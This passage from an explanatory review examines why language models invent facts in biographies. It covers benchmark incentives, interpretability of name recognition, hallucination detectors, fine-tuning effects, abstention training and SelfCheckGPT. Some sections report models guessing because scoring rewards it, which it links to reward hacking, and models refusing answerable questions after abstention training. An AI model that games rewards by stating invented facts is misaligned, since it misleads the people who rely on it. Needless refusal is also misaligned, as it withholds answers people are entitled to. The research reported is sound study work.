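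| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |

They also prove that a calibrated model can do nearly this well. With 100 million mentions, its error rate can be 20.1% or lower. Their summary, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors, is therefore a good approximation for very large collections but a poor one for small ones.

The bound assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. For descriptions of people, a more important assumption is that each correct answer is drawn at random from equally likely options, independently of the others. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of degrees. A model with no information about Tove Marchbank except that she inspects bridges can correctly guess that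 her degree is in civil engineering, as the one that wrote her profile did. For an attribute with a single wrong answer, the term 2/E equals 2, so the bound is uninformative.

An earlier bound, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), has a similar weakness. It does not cover questions or abstention, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of it becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough. To avoid this, Kalai and Vempala had to assume, roughly, that no unseen statement is far more probable than the rest.

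The evidence partly fits the theory. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because training text repeats them constantly. Kalai and colleagues also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between singletons and errors. But models are notorious for inventing books and articles, even though most real publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That would also explain the errors about US senators whose universities were in the training text. The singleton rate sets a minimum for errors, and other causes add more.

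The bound is also a minimum for whole answers, so a biography with one invented prize counts as one error, and so does a biography with six inventions.

### When does guessing pay?

The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Fine-tuned models need not be calibrated, so they can avoid it by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know".

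Xu and colleagues prove that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes as a stronger result than the statistical one. Their proof doesn't contradict the point above, because they count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It shows that a model can't answer every input correctly, but not that it has to make things up.

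Why, then, do finished models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring. Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and takes away L points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, answering pays above 50% confidence. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

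With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than not answering. A random birthday is right once in 365 times, so it raises the expected score slightly, and a penalty of 1/364 of a point would cancel the gain. Most tests have no penalty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

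For the *Nature* version, the researchers measured the downside of caution. They gave four leading models SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions, first as written and then with a simple safeguard in which each model produced two answers, compared them, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The table gives shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from two rounded scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

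| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy score, so a developer who cared only about a leaderboard would leave it out.

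Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. With the scoring stated, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty. The gain at zero penalty is less impressive because the researchers changed the safeguard for that case, so that it picked the better of the two answers instead of declining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

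GPT-5-mini is a clearer test of how much the instructions matter. On the plain questions, it declined to answer 63%, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When the researchers told it that only correct answers earned credit, it declined 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so most of its earlier refusals had been justified. Guessing still raised its accuracy by almost six percentage points, enough to overtake o4-mini.

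### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

These results show that tests reward guesses, but not that the tests made the models guess. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Under the proposed explanation, tests encourage guessing indirectly, because developers keep the data, methods and models that score well, and models that guess score better.

The incentive to guess is also weaker for some questions than others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that a random guess always beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test, but that guessing on a free-form question helps only if the model has some information. A question about someone's university is usually free-form, and a blind guess would hardly raise a test score, so the incentive is probably strongest where the model has a partial clue, such as a city or a profession.

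A more basic objection is that a model's ignorance and its incentive to answer normally occur together. A model that invents a title doesn't know the real one and may also have learned that answering is rewarded. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. The paper's own design compares requests about obscure but real works with requests that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at finding the answer in both cases, but what counts as an honest reply differs.

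*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that rewards matter. The researchers gave models credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives scores. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Some of these experiments used mathematics problems, so the size of the effect may be different for biographies. Still, developers can evidently train models to decline to answer. Claude Opus 4's frequent refusals on questions about people also suggest this.

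Web search supplies some of the facts a model lacks, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search for Marchbank's university finds nothing, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards naming a university.

### What a model falls back on

Neither argument explains why a model writes "University of Sheffield" rather than gibberish. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treat invention as one of several fallbacks that models use under uncertainty. They compared models from the same families that differed in size, amount of training text, or whether they had learned to follow instructions. The weaker models tended to repeat themselves, somewhat better ones produced degenerate text, and the most advanced invented facts. As uncertainty grew within a single long answer, models moved in the opposite direction, from inventions to degenerate text to repetition.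 Random sampling reduced repetition but increased inventions.

On this account, a capable model produces a fluent but false biography instead of an obviously broken one. The false biography is harder to notice than, for example, a profile that repeats "Leeds" forty times, which a web editor would never publish.

Researchers can study why models invent details by using things that don't exist, because any detail about them must be invented. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), models respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones. This gives some support to tests that use imaginary people in place of obscure ones.

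### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched these hidden states for signs that a model recognizes a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, and people can interpret many of them.

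The team asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other.

Some features separated the groups well for all four types of name, and the best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James". Another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", on an invented player called Wilson Brown, and on a film titled *20 Angry Men*.

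To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the smaller model answered 100 questions about unknown names. They also strengthened ten random features for comparison. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the network greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the change.

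The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also crude, at about twice the size of the hidden state, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they do in normal use. The autoencoders learned their features from the pretrained model, yet these features controlled refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have adapted an existing signal to control refusals.

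Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarizes the longer paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that leads to "I don't have enough information" is active by default, and a feature for known names suppresses it. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

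The same thing can happen without interference. If the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the known-name feature may still switch off the refusal. The model then has to continue the sentence and produces something plausible.

This matters for biographies because a model can recognize a person's name without knowing the attribute it is asked about. It might have seen a researcher's name in hundreds of reference lists but never in a sentence about her education. Her name would then be familiar enough for the model to answer a question about any attribute, including her university. The same could presumably happen to a private person who shares a name with someone famous, although neither study tested this.

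Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. The account of half-familiar names therefore rests on case studies, and nobody yet knows what share of invented attributes it explains.

### Detecting trouble before the first word

If a model contains an internal signal of ignorance, software might detect it before any false claim appears. *HALLUCANA* (2024) applied this idea to biographies, checking the model's hidden states for signs of hallucination before and during generation, then intervening to correct the text.

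In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why such signals fail to stop a model from answering. They looked at the model's token scores just before the first word of its reply. From the highest score of any token that could begin an answer, they subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin a deferral, such as "I don't know". A result of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the result matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

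They tested ten open models on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the models carried information about which questions they could answer. Even so, 27% of the unanswerable questions scored zero or higher, with a range from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

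The team traced the score to typically about 5% of each network's components. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the components that favour abstaining cut unsupported answers by about a third but raised unnecessary refusals from 32% to 42%.

A small classifier that took these components as separate inputs judged 81% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for the model's own balance of scores, and reduced unnecessary refusals from 32% to 13%. On two sets of questions not used in its training, it still gained about seven points.

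The classifier has two limitations for a profile of Marchbank. First, Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, and excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. Which university she attended is an answerable question, but the model lacks the answer. Second, their score covers only the start of a reply. A biography may start with facts the model has, such as "Marchbank is a bridge inspector", and the score would not cover a degree mentioned two sentences later.

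Other detectors target more specific errors. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes one that uses only 100 features from a dictionary of about 131,000 and outperforms HaloScope, an earlier detector that uses hidden states. One of its features responds to confusion between entities, which might help detect descriptions that merge people with the same name.

However, an accurate detector may be picking up clues in the question rather than reading the model's knowledge. For example, a question that mentions 2026 is probably too recent for an older model, and a detector could learn this without looking inside the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared detectors that read hidden states with detectors that saw only the question, using 784 questions and three small models.

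The hidden state improved predictions of whether a model would answer wrongly or refuse by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The gain of 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise. Predicting whether an answer would be right was harder. For Qwen, the hidden state added at most about three points, also within the noise.

Qwen's refusals may have little to do with ignorance. All 147 concerned events after the model's training data ended, and nearly every such question named a year. On obscure earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never refused. A private person's education is much more like one of these obscure facts than like an event whose date could prompt a refusal.

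By changing Qwen's hidden state, Kazei could also make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third ended as refusals. In the rest, Qwen went on to attempt an answer. Qwen itself graded the replies, and a stricter grader with web access agreed with it substantially but not completely.

Llama was the exception on correctness. On two established sets of trivia questions, its hidden state improved predictions of whether an answer would be right by 21 to 25 points, and most of that gain remained when Kazei moved the detector from one set of questions to another. He suggests that Llama 3's fine-tuning may explain this, because Meta generated refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently and wrongly. He found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, although Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers included some examples that encourage refusals.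 A comparison of only three models, which differ in many other ways, can't show whether this training produced the stronger signal.

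## What does fine-tuning add to the problem?

Suppose Tove Marchbank's employer fine-tunes a model to write staff profiles. The web editor pairs each of 500 old profiles with the employee's five-field record. Colleagues wrote the profiles and often mentioned a university or a family because they knew the person, but the records contain neither. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the old profiles more probable. Since a record doesn't show where the employee studied, the model can only improve by learning that profiles usually name a university and which universities are common. It will then put a plausible university in Marchbank's profile too.

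The same problem arises when the model is given no record to write from. If the fine-tuning examples are biographies of real people, they will include some facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Even if every statement in them is true, training on them rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for.

### Training biographies that go beyond their tables

*Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced WikiBio, a dataset with this flaw. It pairs the first sentence of each of 728,321 English Wikipedia biographies with the article's table of facts, and a model must write the sentence from the table. The sentences average 26.1 tokens, and only 9.5 of these also occur in the table. These counts overstate the gap, since many of the other tokens are punctuation or words such as "was".

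Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, measured the gap directly. For each pair, three workers judged whether the sentence contained only information that one could infer from the table. By majority vote, 62% of the sentences contained something more. For example, the table for Michael Dahlquist lists his dates, occupation and instrument, but the sentence adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. The 62% is approximate because the workers' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), as they sometimes disagreed about what a reader can reasonably infer.

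Lebret and colleagues' own models made errors about Frederick Parker-Rhodes, a linguist, plant pathologist and computer scientist whose table did not state an occupation. A simple model based on counts of word sequences described him as an English cricketer. One version of their neural model described him as an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton. Lebret and colleagues explain that this version fell back on the most common occupation in Wikipedia for someone who has died. A version that could use every word in the table described him as a British computer scientist. They trained all of these models from scratch on WikiBio, so the errors can't have come from pretraining, but the models were far weaker than current ones.

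Lebret and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective treats a wrong nationality as no worse than a wrong "a" or "the". BLEU, a common measure that counts word sequences shared with the reference sentence, can also reward invention. It gives 0.79 to a sentence that wrongly puts Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead and 0.71 to one that says only that he was a drummer. A developer who kept whichever version scored highest could therefore favor one that invents facts.

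A model trained on such examples can still add less unsupported information than the examples contain. Dhingra and colleagues asked workers to compare sentences and to count anything outside the table as a fault, even if it was true. The workers preferred the best system's sentences to Wikipedia's. They were also judging style and coverage, so their preference doesn't measure faithfulness alone.

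More recently, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation, reported that a model fine-tuned on human estate agents' property descriptions was less faithful to the listing data than a system that tended to copy the supplied facts. The agents' descriptions were also less faithful than the copying system's, and one advertised "nearly 2,000 (1,828)" square feet. Yang suggests that the fine-tuned model had lost its preference for copying from the text it was given.

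This is only indirect evidence about invented attributes. The faithfulness score covers the listed attributes that a description mentions, so an invented fireplace would not affect it. The two systems also differed in more than their training, and Yang considers it debatable whether such vague wording is hallucination. The result supports the narrower point that fine-tuning on loosely written human text can make a model imprecise with the facts it is given.

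### What a model copies from unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the basic mechanism in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that when a model can't work out the answer to a training example, it can still reduce its error by giving the kind of answer such examples usually have. They call this answer, which doesn't depend on the question, an intelligent "blind guess", and they predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

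In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two Llama 2 7B models on multiple-choice questions, changing only the unfamiliar examples. For the first model, the target answers to these were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second towards an even split between B and C.

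Kang and colleagues also ran a test with trivia questions, which is closer to biography. When every training example had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" as their answer instead, the model gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar. A third version used the same number of "I don't know" answers but assigned them at random. That model declined just as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, so the effect depended on which examples had the refusals rather than how many there were.

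The team found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also lost 3 points, guessing was the better policy, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It declined to answer them when there was no penalty for declining. Because the researchers changed only the reward, this is more direct evidence that rewards cause guessing than the benchmark results of Kalai and colleagues.

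If these results carry over to biographies, a model fine-tuned on examples that name a university for every obscure person will name a typical university for Marchbank. Kang and colleagues caution that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

### Damage to facts the model already had

Unfamiliar examples can also make a model worse on subjects it had right before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions based on Wikidata, some of them biographical. They first had to establish which answers the model already had. For each question they used ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted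 the questions into four groups:

- **Highly known:** the most probable answer was right with every prompt.
- **Maybe known:** it was right with some prompts.
- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was right.

Scott McGrew's profession was weakly known. The model's most probable answers included "film director" and "actor", and the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the random samples. Unknown questions made up 36% of the total.

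Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of examples from each group. They first measured accuracy on new questions when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the examples. They measured it again after 50 passes, when the model had learned every example.

| Training examples | Highly known questions, at peak | Highly known questions, after 50 passes | All questions, at peak | All questions, after 50 passes |
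|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 passes through unknown examples, the model failed on almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. All the training answers were true, so errors in the data did not cause the damage. The "maybe known" examples worked best overall, which suggests that fine-tuning can help a model use facts it has only partly learned.

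The team also mixed known and unknown examples in different proportions, and fitted a simple formula to the results:

accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Each unknown example the model learned lowered accuracy about as much as a known one raised it. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. The harm also spread to other kinds of fact, so training on where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. But the model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy peaked, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. Developers can therefore avoid most of the damage by stopping training in time, although this is harder when the training covers many tasks that peak at different times.

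This experiment used a single model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated it with three newer ones in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts that were known before training. Its accuracy on these rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, its accuracy ended at 96%. A larger Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B followed the same trend.

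Researchers disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues thought that the model was probably learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) instead cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that several people studied in Sheffield might then say that other people studied there too.

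Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching models made-up facts about made-up things, some with realistic names, such as the city of "Bergadena", and others with random codes. After a model learned that Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts attached to random codes caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. If the cause were a general habit of answering even when the model doesn't know, or a shortage of storage space, the damage should have been similar in both cases. It therefore seems to come mostly from interference between similar names. Because people's names are often alike, fine-tuning on biographies may be especially prone to this interference, though the experiment does not show that.

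In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied artificial biographies. Each imaginary person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city. No attribute could be inferred from another. The researchers tested the model's knowledge of each person with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so memorized wording would not help.

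The models learned in three stages. They first learned how common each attribute value was, which let them predict as well as possible without information about any individual. They then stayed at that level for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, they learned who had which attributes, and at the same point began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training text. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the old ones. These networks were tiny, with 44 million parameters in the main version (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), but the result agrees with the experiments on real models.

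There is a partial remedy for this forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, then penalized the model for moving away from the copy's predictions:

total penalty = error on the new examples + λ × distance from the copy's predictions

With λ set to 1, accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, the method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7, and a judging model rated the answers slightly higher than those from normal fine-tuning.

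These studies count a hallucination when a model gets something wrong that it used to get right. This is a risk for well-documented people such as senators, but it is less relevant to Marchbank, because a model can't forget her university if it never learned it. For people like her, the experiments by Kang and colleagues are the better guide. Their explanation is compatible with forgetting, since it concerns facts the model never learned.

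### Learning from its own false statements

The false statements in training can also come from the model itself. Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a program scores only the final answer, and training then makes the entire text more or less probable depending on that score. If the final answer is right, any false statements in the reasoning become more probable too.

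Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured this effect in six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They trained each model on 3,609 questions about a collection of articles and stories, and separately on 3,609 trivia questions. GPT-4.1-mini picked out false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers, and turned each into a multiple-choice question with three other wrong options. The researchers gave these questions to versions of each model saved during training, and compared how often the model chose the original false statement before and after the training step that rewarded that statement.

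For the rewarded statements, the rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, with increases of between 3.2 and 6.9 points across all twelve combinations of model and question set. For false statements from questions that the researchers had left out of training, it rose by 0.17 points.

Whether the model had corrected itself made little difference. Atmakuru and Goyal give an example in which the model places Mount Everest in Arizona while reasoning, retracts the claim, and then reaches the right answer. On the trivia questions, the increases for retracted and unretracted statements never differed by more than 0.18 points. The training procedure raises the probability of the words in a claim even when the model goes on to reject it.

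The effect was strongest for hard questions. The training method compares several answers to the same question and gives a right answer a larger boost when most of the others are wrong. So when a model answers a hard question correctly, it also learns more strongly whatever else it wrote before reaching the answer. The models also chose "none of the above", when it was offered, less often after the reward training, by 7.23 points on average. A second pass through the training data did not reduce the false statements. A standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

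An increase of five points on a multiple-choice question is modest, and choosing a false statement from a list is not the same as volunteering it. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this, but they also found that the models became much more likely to generate the statements after the reward. Their comparison statements came from questions outside the training set, so the gap between 4.83 and 0.17 combines the effect of the reward with the effect of training on the question. The facts were also not specific to people. Even so, between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement, so a small effect has many chances to occur. If a model considers two wrong universities before correctly naming a scientist's employer, rewarding the answer could make it slightly more likely to give one of those universities later.

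### Training a model to leave things out

Developers can use the same mechanisms to reduce invention. The simplest method is to remove the unknown examples. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, this prevented most of the decline in accuracy from long training and barely lowered peak accuracy. They report that Meta applied the idea to Llama 3 by matching its instruction examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

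A second method keeps the unknown examples but changes their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a set that was half known and half unknown. At the peak, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of all the questions. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 and right answers from 43 to about 36, a loss of roughly one right answer for every five wrong ones avoided.

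This trade-off is not always so favorable. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) compared abstention training of the kind Meta used for Llama 3 with their own method, VeriFY, which trains a model to check itself. In each VeriFY training example, the model answers a question, then a related question that approaches the same fact from another angle, then the original question again. If the first and last answers agree, the example ends with that answer. Otherwise, it ends with a refusal. A larger model writes the related question and judges whether the two answers agree.

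The table shows the results for three of the eight models on trivia questions. Each cell gives the shares of all questions that the model answered correctly and incorrectly, and it declined the rest. The VeriFY figures are for the variant that leaves out the most text containing errors.

| Model | Before: right / wrong | Abstention training: right / wrong | VeriFY: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
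| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% / 22.0% | 64.3% / 6.9% | 74.7% / 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5% / 40.5% | 33.5% / 5.7% | 52.2% / 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% / 14.8% | 70.2% / 9.5% | 75.8% / 9.7% |

After abstention training, the small Qwen model gave 22 fewer right answers per 100 questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the training removed more right answers than wrong ones, perhaps because Meta had already trained that model to decline to answer. VeriFY left more errors but removed far fewer right answers.

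Altinisik and colleagues excluded the wrong answers in the training examples from the training signal because a model might learn them. The evidence that this was necessary is mixed. Without the exclusion, five of the eight models gave fewer wrong answers, but they also gave fewer right ones because they declined to answer more often.

Self-checking did not transfer well to other models. Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5% of questions after training on examples from a Qwen model, so developers probably need to produce new examples for each model family. Self-checking also helped less on harder questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, 54% of the answers Gemma 2 9B gave after VeriFY training were right, compared with 44% before.

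All of these tests have one fact per question, so a refusal is easy to write. A good training example for a biography would keep the facts that the model has and omit the others, and Kang and colleagues point out that such examples are expensive to collect. Preference training avoids the need for them by having the model write several versions and rewarding the more factual one. Atmakuru and Goyal cite work by Tian and colleagues (2023) and *FLAME* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that training on a model's own answers in this way is better than training on reference facts it lacks. Gekhman and colleagues describe a comparison in which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model either on text from a pretrained model or on text from a version that could consult documents. The second model was less factual, even though its training text was presumably more accurate.

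Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write biographies. The reward added 2 points for each true claim and subtracted 3 for each false one, so including a claim raised the expected reward only if the claim had more than a 60% chance of being true. Checking every claim with FActScore during training would have been too slow, so they trained a reward model to predict the score.

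The reward model can lack knowledge too. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies by GPT-3.5, which included true claims that the reward model could not check. It learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, which encouraged invention. They trained another on biographies by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Unfamiliar claims in these biographies were mostly false, so this one learned to give them low scores.

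After ordinary fine-tuning on reference biographies, 47% of the claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies were true on average. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. The second did this without reducing the number of true claims, so the improvement did not come from cutting true and false claims alike.

The cautious reward model did reduce detail on unfamiliar subjects. In a parallel test on film and book plots, the model with ordinary fine-tuning described *Sam and Friends* as being about a small, yellow, furry dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets. This is much closer to the truth, since *Sam and Friends* was a television puppet show, but it tells the reader very little. In the biographies, more than a third of the claims were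 false even with the cautious reward model.

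## Can disagreement between repeated answers expose an invention?

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, they got three different dates. Even someone who didn't know the birthday could tell that at least two were wrong. Self-consistency checks automate this comparison. They don't require a record of the person, a search engine or access to the model's internals, so a web editor could run one on any commercial chatbot.

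Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, score each sentence of a text by how much it disagrees with repeated samples from the model. In their example, a model trained on plenty of text about Lionel Messi gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", so repeated samples will agree. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities, so each sample may name a different one.

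### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

The procedure is short:

1. Request a text at a temperature of 0, so that the model picks its most probable words. This is the main answer.
2. Send the same request N more times at a temperature of 1, so that the samples can differ.
3. Compare each sentence of the main answer with each sample and average the results. A score near 0 means that the samples agree with the sentence, and a score near 1 means that they do not.

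Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare the answers. Of the two that worked best, one uses entailment software and the other uses a language model as judge.

In the entailment version, the software takes a sample and a sentence and produces one number for entailment, zₑ, and one for contradiction, z꜀. It also produces a number for "neutral", which SelfCheckGPT does not use.

P(contradiction) = exp(z꜀) ÷ (exp(zₑ) + exp(z꜀))

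sentence score = (sum of P(contradiction) over the N samples) ÷ N

In the prompt version, the program asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence and records x = 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply.

sentence score = (sum of x over the N samples) ÷ N

As a made-up example, suppose a model with no record to work from writes "Tove Marchbank was born in Leeds", and the editor then draws five samples.

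| Sample | Birthplace given | P(contradiction) | Does the sample support "Leeds"? | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds | 0.02 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | York | 0.97 | No | 1 |
| 3 | Leeds | 0.03 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Bradford | 0.96 | No | 1 |
| 5 | None | 0.50 | No | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.50** | | **0.60** |

For the first sample, zₑ = 3 and z꜀ = −1 would give exp(−1) ÷ (exp(3) + exp(−1)), or about 0.02.

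The fifth sample doesn't mention a birthplace, and the prompt version counts this fully against the sentence. A true detail that most biographies leave out, such as a middle name, can therefore get a high score even if no sample contradicts it. The entailment version allows only entailment or contradiction, so its result for a sample that does neither is fairly arbitrary. Neither score depends on where Marchbank was really born, so if it was Leeds, the check has cast doubt on a true sentence.

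### The test on GPT-3's biographies

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individuals from the WikiBio dataset. They avoided very obscure subjects by choosing from the longest fifth of the test set's entries. Annotators labelled 27.0% of the passages' 1,908 sentences accurate, 33.1% partly inaccurate ("minor inaccurate") and 39.9% entirely invented ("major inaccurate"). Two people labelled 201 of the sentences and agreed substantially on whether each was accurate (a kappa of 0.75). Where they differed, the team kept the harsher label.

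The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). To flag sentences, a user has to pick a cut-off score. A lower cut-off flags more sentences, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUC-PR summarizes precision across the whole range of recall, and a perfect detector gets 100. A detector that scores sentences at random gets 72.96, the percentage of GPT-3's sentences that contained an error, because its flags are right that often at any cut-off.

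The table gives AUC-PR for three tasks. SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples. Its "rarest word" version finds which word in a sentence occurs least often in the samples.

| Method | Finding any inaccurate sentence | Finding invented sentences in mixed passages | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 |
| GPT-3's own word probabilities (average) | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 |
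| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 |
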